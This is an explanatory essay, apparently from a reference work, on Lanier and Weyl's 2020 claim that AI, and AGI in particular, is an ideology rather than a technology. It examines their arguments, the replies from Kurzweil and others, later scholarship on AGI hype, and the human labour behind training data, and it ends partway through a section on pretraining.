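# The argument that AGI is an ideology rather than a technology

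## What did Lanier and Weyl argue in 2020?

The argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an ideology rather than a technology is roughly that the idea of a machine doing all human mental work without people is a political belief that many mistake for a description of engineering. Its main statement is *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, a short essay that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist E. Glen Weyl published in WIRED on 15 March 2020. They argued that the phrase "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any particular set of techniques, that it hides the people whose work makes the systems run, and that faith in machines independent of people helps a small elite gather wealth and power. An ideology here means a shared set of beliefs about how things are and should be, which guides what people do and benefits some of them more than others.

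Lanier and Weyl both worked at Microsoft when they wrote the essay. Lanier, a founder of the field of virtual reality and a critic of digital culture, had been there since 2006, as UnHerd notes. Weyl had co-written *Radical Markets*, a book on redesigning markets and voting, and had founded the RadicalxChange foundation to pursue such ideas. In 2020 he was a political economist in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, according to the podcast Moral Imagination (2020), which interviewed him that September about the ideology of AI, central planning and technocracy (rule by experts who design systems for people who have little say in them). Lanier's post, Prime Unifying Scientist, is in the same office, as he and Weyl explain in a later podcast, Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*.

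WIRED published the essay four days after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic, but it opens with the fear that China will win a race to build AI. Lanier and Weyl describe what they call the usual narrative: AI needs ever more data, and China, unlike liberal democracies, does not limit data collection and can direct its resources centrally. In this narrative, whichever power first reaches "superhuman intelligence" will probably dominate, so the West must sacrifice privacy to compete. Lanier and Weyl suggest that the West's weakness is instead the idea of AI itself. Their two main examples are China, where they point to a large hidden workforce that labels data, and Taiwan, where citizens help to build public digital systems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020*, an early digest of the field, summarises the essay under security and risk,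 which fits its opening better than its middle, rather than in the chapter on jobs and labour.

### AI, AGI and the target of the essay

Definitions of AI often list things that computers can do. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a paper on AI and political power, defines AI as technologies that let computers draw inferences from data, generate text and images, pursue goals within constraints and learn from past behaviour. Most systems now called AI depend on machine learning, in which engineers have a program adjust itself to fit examples instead of writing out the rules it should follow. These examples, called training data, are text, images or records of what people did.

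To build a program that tells cats from dogs, engineers collect photographs, and people label each one "cat" or "dog". The program guesses the label, compares its guess with the correct one, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to improve the guess. After many such corrections, it can sort new photographs. When the numbers belong to a neural network, a web of simple units in many layers, engineers call the method deep learning.

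AGI means a machine that can do the full range of human mental work, and a superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. People disagree about what would count as either. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe AGI as highly contested and say that talk of it worsens several traps, including an "illusion of consensus".

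Lanier and Weyl write "AI", never "AGI", and call the prize in the supposed race "superhuman intelligence". They attack the belief that technology from a small group of experts can and should become independent of people and eventually replace much of humanity, instead of working alongside people. That target is narrower than everything companies sell as AI.

That is close to what others call AGI. OpenAI, which Microsoft funds, describes its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a tract that urges governments and companies not to build AGI, interprets the three letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and suggests that many people implicitly mean this combination by the term. Its definition centres on autonomy, the property that Lanier and Weyl regard as an illusion.

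Weyl made the target explicit the following year in a paper with six co-authors, who did not include Lanier. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticises "a vision of autonomous machine intelligence" that seeks to match and then surpass people, both at particular tasks and in general ability. It avoids naming AGI as its target because the term denotes an end state, while the seven want to describe what laboratories do now with money, people and machines. Many of them also think the end state is so poorly defined that opposing it would make it seem more solid than it is. AGI is therefore a fair name for what the 2020 essay attacks, though Weyl and some of his allies think that even using the name gives the idea some credence.

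### The four claims

The essay is brief and moves quickly from terminology to economics to geopolitics. It makes four separate claims. Lanier and Weyl do not number their points, so the labels below are only for convenience.

1. The naming claim: "AI" picks out no definite class of techniques, only a way of thinking about software.
2. The labour claim: talk of autonomous machines hides the people whose work and data the systems depend on.
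3. The dependence claim: outside a narrow class of problems, AI cannot do without people, so replacing them is a mirage.
4. The power claim: believing in autonomous AI concentrates wealth and political power.

Lanier and Weyl support the naming claim by comparing AI with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology is defined by size, so anyone with the right instrument can check whether a device works at the scale of billionths of a metre. Whether something counts as AI depends on whether its task seems to need intelligence, and judgements about that change over time. Their example is software that alters faces on social media, which engineers called image processing fifteen years earlier but which was called AI by 2020. They attribute the change partly to marketing. Lanier is blunter in the Beauty at Work conversation, where he calls AI "a marketing term for funding computer science" and denies that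 it is a technical term that excludes anything.

Siddarth and colleagues reject defining AI by a set of techniques. Methods such as deep neural networks, they write, were not standard in AI for most of its history, and statisticians used them for years with little interest in AI's aims. A list of techniques also leaves out the labour and natural resources that the systems consume. Counting all digital technology as AI, on the other hand, would make the term meaningless. They instead define a set of commitments that they find in the leading laboratories: competing with human ability, seeking autonomy from human input and, as a practical consequence, centralising money and decisions. This is the most developed form of the naming claim. For Lanier and Weyl, a philosophy of what computers are for, one among several, unites the field, rather than its techniques. Weyl does not use "ideology" only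 for views he opposes. In *Political Ideologies for the 21st Century* (2022), he suggests that only ideologies with a coherent vision of technology's future are likely to thrive.

Lanier and Weyl illustrate their claim about labour with a program that tells cats from dogs. It can be described as a machine that has learned to see, or as the work of many people whose examples together defined the visual differences between cats and dogs rigorously for the first time. They hold that every system called AI can be described in the second way, and that the choice of description matters because talk of a learning machine draws attention away from what people did and what they are responsible for.

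Lanier's later comments suggest a modest reading of the labour claim, in which the usual description of AI leaves people out but is not false. In the Beauty at Work conversation, he compares a large AI model to a figure-ground picture, in which the viewer can see either of two shapes. A model can be seen as a thing in its own right or as something like Wikipedia with statistics added, and he says there is "no absolute truth to one or the other". He argues for the second view on the grounds that it helps people write better prompts and makes the young feel less obsolete.

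The 2020 essay also makes an economic complaint. People supply data, examples of behaviour and solutions to problems online, but nobody counts this as work. Companies get these contributions through an unrecorded barter for free services. Lanier and Weyl link this to the fact that under a tenth of Americans officially work in the technology sector, compared with 30 to 40 percent in the leading industries of the 1960s. They favour a remedy called data dignity, which *Community by Design* (2025) describes as fair pay, recognition and decent conditions for people who produce data.

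The points so far don't rule out a machine that one day manages alone. The dependence claim does, but Lanier and Weyl state it only in a subordinate clause, as a premise. They write that, given that "any such replacement is a mirage", the ideology of AI resembles earlier ideologies that also wanted systems from a technical elite to replace ordinary human judgement. The only support for this premise is elsewhere in the essay, in the discussion of hidden labellers and in a general view, discussed below, that no intelligence works alone. Lanier and Weyl offer no argument from the mathematics of learning and don't list any tasks that machines will never do.

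Yet the political argument depends on that premise. The earlier ideologies Lanier and Weyl have in mind are technocracy and centrally planned socialism. In both, a few people designed a system to decide for everyone and described the result as rational or inevitable. If machines really could take over from people, the likeness would be loose, since the planners themselves might be displaced. If they cannot, handing judgement to a machine means handing it to whoever designed it, and calling the machine autonomous makes the designers' role hard to see.

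Part of the power claim is that the idea of AI lets a small group of technologists and investors collect the rewards of work done by a great many people. The other part is that AI suits governments that want central control, so Lanier and Weyl find it unsurprising that the Chinese Communist Party likes it and more surprising that Western leaders do. A race between two powers that both believe in AI would push both toward centralisation. *A Widening Gulf*, a chapter of *Plurality*, the book Weyl later wrote with the Taiwanese politician and programmer Audrey Tang, develops the same worry. It argues that because models improve with more data and capital, societies that pool both pull ahead in the perceived race, and the rest come under pressure to allow the same concentration.

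The 2021 paper explains more clearly than the essay why believing in autonomy should have this effect, apart from the cost of computers. Siddarth and colleagues argue that a laboratory which wants credit for an autonomous intelligence has a reason to put as many resources as possible "inside the box" and to involve as few people as possible in making it, because visible helpers weaken the claim to autonomy. Trying to demonstrate autonomy therefore concentrates money and decisions in a small team.

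### The humanist objection and the pluralist objection

Lanier and Weyl reject the AI way of thinking on two grounds, which they call humanist and pluralist. The humanist objection is that people have a special place in the world and are the ultimate source of the value on which AI systems depend. The pluralist objection is that no intelligence, human or machine, is ever truly autonomous, because everything anyone achieves depends on a social setting in which other people give the achievement its meaning.

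The humanist and pluralist objections are easy to confuse because they recommend the same things. The humanist objection separates people from machines, while the pluralist one applies to a lone human genius as much as to a computer. Siddarth and colleagues make the pluralist objection when they complain that the dominant vision "misconstrues intelligence as autonomous rather than social and relational". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which draws on the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, reaches a political conclusion from a similar starting point. It argues that AI can contribute intelligent solutions to social problems only if people can dispute those solutions, and not if experts alone design them from above.

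The two objections also seem to divide Lanier and Weyl. In the second part of the Beauty at Work conversation, Weyl says that Lanier's first instinct is to stress the uniqueness of human beings, while his own is to stress diversity. Weyl sees value in nature and potentially in machines or complex human systems, and he is willing to call corporations, religions and democracies superintelligences. He resists AI's "totalizing narrow singularity". Lanier agrees that they differ and traces the difference to his work as a technologist. He argues that a technology can't be defined without saying whom it benefits, and that one meant for nobody in particular ends up benefiting whoever owns the server. "Lose people, lose technology," he says. Weyl doubts that the difference matters much in practice.

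Both men are humanists in a looser sense. The blog post *It's like poetry, they rhyme* compares Lanier's 2010 list of humanistic computer designers with Weyl's 2021 list and finds several names on both, including the personal computing pioneers Douglas Engelbart and Alan Kay. The post also observes that neither Lanier and Weyl nor the people they argue with have a good way to define what separates this tradition from its rivals, although both sides seem to want one.

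The word "mirage" in the essay has two possible readings. It could mean that machines will always need human data, labels and correction to work, which is a causal claim that experiments can help test. It could also mean that what machines do has worth or meaning only through people, and a machine that ran for a century without human help would not refute that. The essay does not choose between these readings. Its economic passages suggest the first, while its humanist and pluralist objections are closer to the second.

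### What the essay does not claim

Lanier and Weyl's argument is less sweeping than their title suggests. They praise deep learning and call computation an essential technology. They do not predict that progress will stop or deny that a program may beat every human at some task. Several of their most quotable sentences offer two possibilities. For example, AI might be achieving unprecedented results in medicine and robotics, or a way of talking about software might be keeping us from celebrating the people who achieve them. Siddarth and colleagues are more direct. They discuss deep transformer networks (the design behind today's language models) and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts according to a score. They write that the danger comes from deploying such tools in pursuit of exceeding human abilities as fast as possible, not from the technologies themselves.

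Lanier and Weyl want democracies to keep competing with authoritarian states, but to do so by drawing many more citizens into building and improving technology. They expect this to be more productive.

### Which claims can stand alone

The four claims are more independent than the flow of the essay suggests. Even if "AI" were as loose a term as "medicine", with no single technique behind it, machines called AI could still replace people. And if engineers agreed to use "AI" only for neural networks above a certain size, the term would have as objective a measure as "nanotechnology" does, but the people who label photographs would be just as hard to see.

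The labour claim, that people's work has gone into an AI system, can be true even if the dependence claim, that the system will go on needing such work, is false. Someone could accept the points about hidden workers and unpaid data, think those workers deserve credit and money, and still expect the next generation of machines to need them less.

Permanent dependence on people would not by itself concentrate power. If AI systems always needed fresh human work, and the people who supplied it could bargain over the terms, the income might spread quite widely. Power could also be concentrated even if AI autonomy were real. In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), Lanier likened the AI economy to the building of pyramids, work that people do in the name of a deity but that in practice serves an elite. That elite gains whether or not the deity exists. A reader who expects fully autonomous machines could fear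 concentrated power even more than Lanier and Weyl do, since the owners of such machines would no longer need anyone's labour. But that reader would have to give up the comparison with central planning, which works only while there are human planners behind the machine.

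## Why do they call AI an ideology, and is that a reason to doubt it?

Lanier had described AI as a belief twenty years before the WIRED essay. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked a body of ideas that he named "cybernetic totalism". He published the essay on Edge, a website where scientists and technologists debate each other, and listed six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
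2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or is a side effect that doesn't matter.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, is the best description of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law, by which computers get about twice as fast for the same money every year and a half, will improve the quality of software as well as the speed of hardware.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020.

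The list mixes metaphysics with engineering. No experiment will settle whether people are "nothing more than" patterns, but the belief about software could turn out true or false. Lanier asked readers to judge his objection to the sixth belief separately from his views on the other five. His objection was technical, since he thought believers confuse the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which crash.

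As evidence, Lanier noted that his laptop had indexed his files in an hour ten years earlier, while his much faster new one needed all night. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Many procedures take far more than twice as long on a problem twice the size, and large programs accumulate old code that new code doesn't fit. He expected hardware to keep improving while software stayed mediocre, until nearly everyone on "a planet of helpdesks" was employed maintaining software.

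Lanier comes closest to the 2020 title when he discusses the second belief and writes that AI is "better understood as a belief system instead of a technology". His reason concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine could pass because it had become cleverer or because the judge had become less clever, and Lanier thought the latter happened every day. His examples were people who borrowed money they didn't need so that software would give them a better credit score, and people who put up with Microsoft Word's guesses about what they wanted to type. He concluded that not believing in AI has a practical advantage, because believers tolerate bad programs. This claim is about how the belief affects people, and it could be true even if a thinking machine arrived the following year.

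Lanier pictured everyone drawing a "circle of empathy" around the beings they treat as near equals, and he left computers outside his own. He had practical reasons for this, but he acknowledged that the choice ultimately rested on "my particular faith".

### The replies of 2000 and 2001

Some of the people Lanier had in mind recognised themselves in his criticism. In *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, Anders Sandberg (2000) wrote to a mailing list of extropians, who hoped technology would help people overcome their biological limits. Sandberg thought Lanier was criticising an "unconsidered" ideology, agreed with him to some extent, and admitted to writing some of the "badly thought out fluff" himself.

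The fullest answer came from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whose forecasts Lanier had singled out. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) rejected the label "cybernetic totalist" and replied mostly as an engineer. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", which means being too absorbed in present difficulties to see where one's field is going. He recalled that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, so they doubted a plan to finish it in fifteen years. At a constant pace the job would have taken ten thousand years, but if the yearly output doubled every year, it would be finished in year fourteen.

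Kurzweil also gave figures for software. In 1985, a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000, and by 2001 one with a vocabulary of 100,000 words cost $50. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. He also corrected the date Lanier had given. He expected $1,000 of hardware to match the brain by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030. The "singularity", which he took to mean the time when machine intelligence dominates biological intelligence, would come in perhaps 2040 or 2050. He expected much of the software to come from reverse engineering the brain, region by region.

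In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier had already asked whether such curves predict anything or only connect milestones chosen to fit. Kurzweil answered that the curves became clearer as he added points. Both were partly wrong about software. Lanier did not expect programs to write working code, as they now do. Kurzweil looked mainly to models of the brain, but programs learned to code from huge quantities of human text and code. He did list neural networks among the promising methods, and his dates have held up better than his prediction about the main method.

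Kurzweil also helped Lanier's case by using religious language. After denying that the coming change was a doomsday, he called evolution "a spiritual direction", a movement toward more of the qualities that people attribute to God in infinite measure. That language has no bearing on the genome or the speech recogniser. Kurzweil's most pointed criticism was that Lanier "just assumes his conclusion" when he holds that a computer cannot be as subtle or as conscious as a brain.

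### Two men call each other religious

The same disagreement came up in 2008, when Lanier recorded a video conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thinks superhuman AI is possible and a danger to human survival. A blog notice, *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), lists topics including Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, as a "pure expression of AI", and Yudkowsky's defence of the "ideology" of AI research.

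*It's like poetry, they rhyme* transcribes the best-known exchange, in which Yudkowsky asked Lanier whether he would lose or gain something if somebody explained tomorrow how consciousness works. Lanier called the question absurd, because he did not think consciousness was a machine or that it "works" at all. Yudkowsky asked how a person who does not understand consciousness can be sure that nobody could ever explain it. Lanier said that he was the one admitting ignorance, so this was like talking to a religious fundamentalist. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know but I'm willing to find out" is science, and that ruling out any explanation in advance is religion.

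Lanier argues that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience, so experience cannot be explained away as other appearances can. Yudkowsky argues that a person's ignorance of something is a fact about the person and gives no information about the thing. Neither argument bears on whether AGI is possible, because a machine could design drugs or run a company whether or not it had any subjective experience of doing so.

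Lanier broadened the accusation in his 2010 book, *You Are Not a Gadget*. In the passage reproduced in the same post, he puts AI researchers in one tribe with Linux programmers, the Creative Commons movement and Web 2.0 companies. He thinks that recent digital culture cares more about the network than about the people in it. He allows that not every member of the tribe holds every belief he criticises, and he worries more about the people who use its tools than about the technologists. He compares the tribe with the early followers of Marx and Freud, who claimed a scientific foundation, saw themselves as at war with religion, and then "invented their own fantasies that were just as weird". He adds that the tribe means well and that its members are his friends and mentors. We can learn little about AI in particular from a category this broad, since someone can write free software without any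 interest in AI. A year later, the podcaster Socrates (2011) interviewed him about a narrower charge, given in the interview's title, *Jaron Lanier: The Singularity Is A Religion for Geeks*.

### The religion with priests

In *The Myth of AI* (2014), Lanier develops the religious comparison at length, saying that AI adds "a layer of religious thinking" to a technical field. He says believers in AI expect a threshold after which everything changes, as others expect the end of days. Beyond it they see a supremely powerful being, which people might hope to influence but must hold in awe. In his comparison, the owners of the largest computers are the priesthood, and they collect offerings from translators, because translation software needs fresh examples of translators' work every day.

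"The mythology is the problem, not the algorithms," he writes. He had himself been chief scientist of a face recognition company that Google bought. *Artificial intelligence isn't just technology, it's also a religion* (Open to Debate, 2022) describes a public debate in which he again separated the engineering and science of AI from the stories people tell about them, "perhaps the religion of it".

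One argument in Lanier's 2014 essay doesn't depend on religion. Enthusiasts say that knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially, so full understanding must be close. Lanier answers that an accelerating traveller can't predict when he will arrive unless he knows the distance. He is right, and this weakens Kurzweil's genome example. Biochemists in 1985 knew roughly how many letters of the genome they had to read, but nobody in 2001 or 2014 could say how many discoveries were needed to get from existing programs to general intelligence. But the unknown distance could be short, so Lanier's argument counts equally against confidence that AGI is near and confidence that it is far off.

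### Three senses of "ideology"

Someone who calls AGI an ideology may mean any of three things. In the descriptive sense, a group of people share certain beliefs and act on them. In the functional sense, the beliefs serve somebody, for instance by attracting investors. In the critical sense, the beliefs are false, or the people who hold them lack good grounds for them. Lanier and Weyl (2020) use the word in all three senses without saying when they switch, so it is worth asking whether each sense gives a reason to think that AGI will not happen.

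The charge of ideology fits some people better than others. *It's like poetry, they rhyme* proposes a half-joking score. A person gets one point for believing in the singularity and one for "campus imperialism", Lanier's phrase for treating one's own discipline as the key to everyone else's. Spending half one's time on autonomous machines adds a point, and spending half on tools that strengthen human thinking subtracts one. Two points make someone a cybernetic totalist. The post gives Kurzweil three and Yudkowsky zero or one, and admits possible bias. The scores only show who believes that such machines are coming, and that belief may still be true.

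Anyone who concludes that AGI will not happen because it is an ideology in the functional sense commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a belief is true by where it came from or who gains from it. For example, vaccine makers profit from the belief that vaccines work, but that belief is true.

Spaceflight is a closer parallel to AGI. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who published the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, shared the cosmists' belief that humanity would spread through the universe and overcome death. Later the Soviet Union and the United States each used space travel as proof of the merits of its own political system. These beliefs and political motives didn't make the rocket equation wrong or prevent a satellite from reaching orbit in 1957.

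Nuclear power shows that an ideology can be wrong about a technology that works. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". Engineers built the reactors, but customers still pay for electricity. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies to AGI the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and publicly performed vision of a good future that science will bring. Scholars first developed the concept partly by studying how the American and South Korean governments promoted nuclear energy. Such a vision can mislead people about what a real technology will cost, how dangerous it is and who will control it. AGI might likewise be built without bringing the promised abundance.

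A person's interests affect how much weight their word deserves. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within five years at 20 percent, then hears the head of an AI company announce that it will arrive by then. Suppose also that, because investors like to hear it, the executive would say this with 95 percent probability if it were true and 90 percent if it were false. The announcement multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the 20 percent to 21. The executive's interest makes the announcement very weak evidence for AGI by that date, but it would be evidence against it only if the executive were more likely to make the announcement if the claim were false than if it were true.

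An ideology can also help bring about what it predicts. Lanier himself wrote in 2000 that treating technology as autonomous is "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". Barkett cites sociologists who found that promising a technology attracts money, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise easier to keep. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a single round in April 2025, a record for a private technology start-up. If AGI is possible at all, a belief that attracts that much money makes it more likely. To that extent, calling AGI an ideology in the functional sense supports the opposite of what sceptics want to conclude.

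If "ideology" is meant in the critical sense, inferring from the label that we should doubt AGI is valid but circular. If the belief in AGI is false, AGI will not happen, but someone must already have shown by other means that the belief is false. If the belief merely lacks good grounds, that is a reason to stop being sure of it. So calling the belief an ideology adds no reason for doubt beyond the arguments behind the label. Lanier's arguments are the brittleness of software (2000), the unknown distance to AGI (2014), and the dependence of AI on human work (2014 and 2020). These are claims about machines, so evidence can count for or against them.

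### Does a vague word name anything?

Lanier and Weyl's claim about the term "AI" might seem to offer a more direct reason for doubt. If "AI" picks out no definite class of things, perhaps nothing exists that could become general or superhuman. The linguist Emily Bender gives the most careful recent version of this argument. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) reviews how people have used the term and declines to define it. She traces it to the proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. They needed one name to cover a set of unrelated problems and to distinguish their work from the rival field of cybernetics.

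The term "AI" now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, recommend films, match photographs of faces and produce text. Bender says that these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and that giving them one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything. The shared name also lets a company selling a very different program benefit from the reputation of a fluent chatbot.

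Her warning to buyers is sound. An employer can't judge whether a program for screening job applicants works by how well a chatbot writes. But a loose word can still cover real things. Weeds take over gardens even though botanists have no definition of "weed", and the grasses, vines and small trees it covers share only the fact that gardeners don't want them. The variety of things people call AI also doesn't rule out a single system that could do many of them. Bender lists machine translation and language models as different technologies, but a single large language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions about photographs, so her picture of separate, purpose-built systems no longer fits those tasks.

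Bender argues that language models seem so versatile because people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, even when there is none. In 1966, for example, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that turned a user's statements back into questions, and he was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Bender's argument explains why users credit a fluent machine with too much understanding, but not why a translation is accurate or a program runs, both of which a person can check without imagining a mind.

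The meaning of "AI" has also both widened and narrowed. Lanier and Weyl complained that image processing came to be called AI once marketing departments wanted it to be. Kurzweil complained in 2001 that people stop calling a technique AI as soon as it works, which leaves AI as "the set of problems we have not yet solved". Someone who measures progress by what people currently call AI will overestimate it in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

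Jon Lindsay, a scholar who finds the excitement about AGI suspicious in itself, points out in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) that some definitions of AGI ask only for economically useful kinds of thinking, while others describe a new form of superintelligent life. *Unsocial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and two co-authors, had already sorted the definitions then in use into a taxonomy. It argued that people who present their definitions as technical are in fact choosing which abilities matter and to whom. The definitions it collected date from an earlier stage of the debate, but people defining AGI still have to make those choices.

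According to Belsunces Gonçalves, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. This definition doesn't measure generality, since a company could earn that much from narrow products and a fully general machine might earn nothing. A forecast that names specific tasks and a date can at least be proved wrong. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028, which is at most two years away.

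### Studies of how people talk about AGI

Several scholars have recently made charges like Lanier's, usually without discussing his essays, and most of them studied texts rather than machines. Barkett compared *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about ten thousand words by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Both appeared in the autumn of 2024. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which involves reading closely for what a writer's choice of words includes, leaves out and makes seem natural.

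Barkett found the same four moves in both Altman's and Amodei's essays. First, both writers reject the role of prophet but then make prophecies. Amodei, for example, criticises AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then foresees the defeat of most infectious diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Second, they present AGI as the next step in a history already heading towards it, as when Altman reduces decades of contested bets to the words "deep learning worked". Third, they concede a risk but immediately absorb it into an optimistic conclusion. Fourth, they describe a future that nobody could reach without companies like theirs, but hardly mention the companies.

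Two essays are a small sample, and Barkett acknowledges that there is no comparable company whose leader wrote differently. The method also makes it hard for Amodei to avoid looking like a prophet, whether or not he includes caveats. Barkett answers that a genuine caveat narrows the claims that come after it. Amodei does discuss five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett counts that discussion as rhetoric too, partly because the numbers in Amodei's forecasts don't come from a model. Readers could reasonably disagree with that judgment. The paper leaves open whether the forecasts are right, and Barkett writes that the point is "not that Altman and Amodei are wrong".

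Belsunces Gonçalves goes further on weaker grounds. He sorted what he describes as a series of statements and documents from leading figures in AGI into nine areas of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it means, what it would be for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. He argues that these uncertainties sustain "deep hype", whose promises, unlike those of ordinary hype, are too far in the future for anyone to check, so investors never reach the point of disappointment.

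He takes for granted what he would need to show. He begins by saying that researchers dispute whether AGI is feasible, and later writes that it is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but nothing in between settles the dispute. His theory also covers both the investor Marc Andreessen, who has called slowing AI down a form of murder, and Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* that the world should shut its development down. If hope, alarm, calls for regulation and calls against it all add to the hype, it is hard to imagine a statement that would count against the theory.

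In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025), an essayist who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls talk of superintelligence an "apparatus of power" that draws attention from present harms, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers, toward hypothetical ones. He observes, though not from a systematic sample, that the loudest warnings come from people who are building the systems, and names Altman and Elon Musk. He adds that President Biden's 2023 executive order placed its strongest obligations on the largest models. Self-interest explains only part of this pattern. Yudkowsky builds no such systems and wants nobody else to, and the order required companies to give the government technical information, which they had no obvious reason to want.

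O'Sullivan also traces the idea to science fiction, from Isaac Asimov to William Gibson, and treats these origins as a reason to doubt the forecast. But H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and the physicist Leo Szilard had read it before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil draw on the most material. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers for the unstated assumptions behind the idea that AI threatens human existence. They say it is highly contested whether AI could plausibly outgrow human control. Their judgement is more cautious than Belsunces Gonçalves's and rests on a clearer set of sources.

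In her article's section on AI as an ideology, Bender adopts the view of Ali Alkhatib, who wrote in 2024 that AI is a project to shift authority and autonomy from individuals to "centralized structures of power". Alkhatib was rejecting the approach of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who ask how a system works, for instance whether it follows rules written by a programmer or learned from examples. He asks instead what the system does to the people who have to deal with it. His definition suits an inquiry into welfare agencies that use software to refuse benefits, but it cannot help anyone estimate what machines will be able to do, because it deliberately leaves out their abilities.

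Bender also cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who traced the goal of AGI back through transhumanism, effective altruism and related movements to twentieth-century eugenics. This history may explain why some enthusiasts rank people and machines on a single scale of intelligence, and it is a reason to examine that scale. But it would be the genetic fallacy again to conclude from this history that AGI is impossible.

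All these critics argue more convincingly against the claim that AGI *must* come than against the claim that it *can*. Rockets reached orbit because governments chose to pay for them, and companies and investors are likewise choosing to pay for AGI. O'Sullivan worries that people who accept AGI as inevitable will stop asking whether anyone should build it. Someone sure that AGI is possible can share this worry, as the tract *Keep the Future Human* shows. Even Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that no particular story of the century was inevitable, although he made an exception for the acceleration of technology itself.

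### The sceptics' own creeds and interests

If having interests and creeds is a reason to doubt believers in AGI, it is also a reason to doubt sceptics. Lanier says that part of his case rests on faith, and the view that people have a special place in the world is as much a creed as any of the six beliefs he lists. He and Weyl have books to promote, as well as a reform programme, data dignity, that would lose much of its appeal if machines soon stopped needing people's data. Scholars of hype have careers in finding it, and they have had their own conference since September 2025. Lanier's phrase "campus imperialism" also applies to them when they treat a question about what machines can do as entirely a question about how people talk.

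However, a company that overstates the case for AGI may gain billions of dollars, while an academic who overstates the case against it may gain a publication. As Barkett points out, the companies also know things about their systems that outsiders cannot check, so the public depends more on their word. Lanier and Weyl's employer was funding OpenAI when they wrote that the replacement of people was a mirage. By the reasoning about testimony above, a statement that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than one that serves it, though it still falls well short of proof.

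An ideology does most harm when it protects a view from any possible evidence, and Lanier's early writing came close to this. In 2000 he wrote that a program would certainly win the annual Turing test competition some day, and that its success could just as well mean that people had made themselves stupid. By that reasoning, no conversation with a machine, however good, could change a sceptic's mind. The 2020 claim that AI depends on people is easier to test, at least if it is about what machines need in order to work. It would be false if AI systems kept working and improving while people contributed less and less to them.

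## How much human work goes into an AI system?

In the WIRED essay, Lanier and Weyl mention the human work behind a language model in one sentence, where they write that OpenAI's "much celebrated text-generation algorithm" learned from millions of websites that people had produced. They presumably meant GPT-2, a 2019 model that could continue a news story plausibly for a few paragraphs. The writing people put on websites is still the largest human contribution to a model, measured in hours. But companies have since added several kinds of paid work, which now cost them billions of dollars a year.

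### From web pages to a working chatbot

The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses text that already exists. The program predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and its numbers are adjusted when the prediction is wrong. After trillions of predictions, it has learned grammar, a great many facts and some ability to program. The text comes from books, academic papers, code and social media. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, write that they know of no payment to the people who wrote the web pages. Reuters, Wiley, Reddit and some other publishers and platforms have sold licences to AI companies, but most of the text comes from people who got nothing from those companies. Some of them, such as newspaper reporters and university professors, had already been paid by their employers for the work, but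 volunteers who answered strangers' questions on programming forums have never been paid for it.

Web text also includes spam and descriptions of abuse that companies don't want their chatbots to repeat. People read and label samples of the text, and engineers use the labels to train a smaller program that sorts the rest. Some people label data without realizing it. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, for example, engineers reused people's answers to reCAPTCHA puzzles, which keep spam programs out of websites, as training data.

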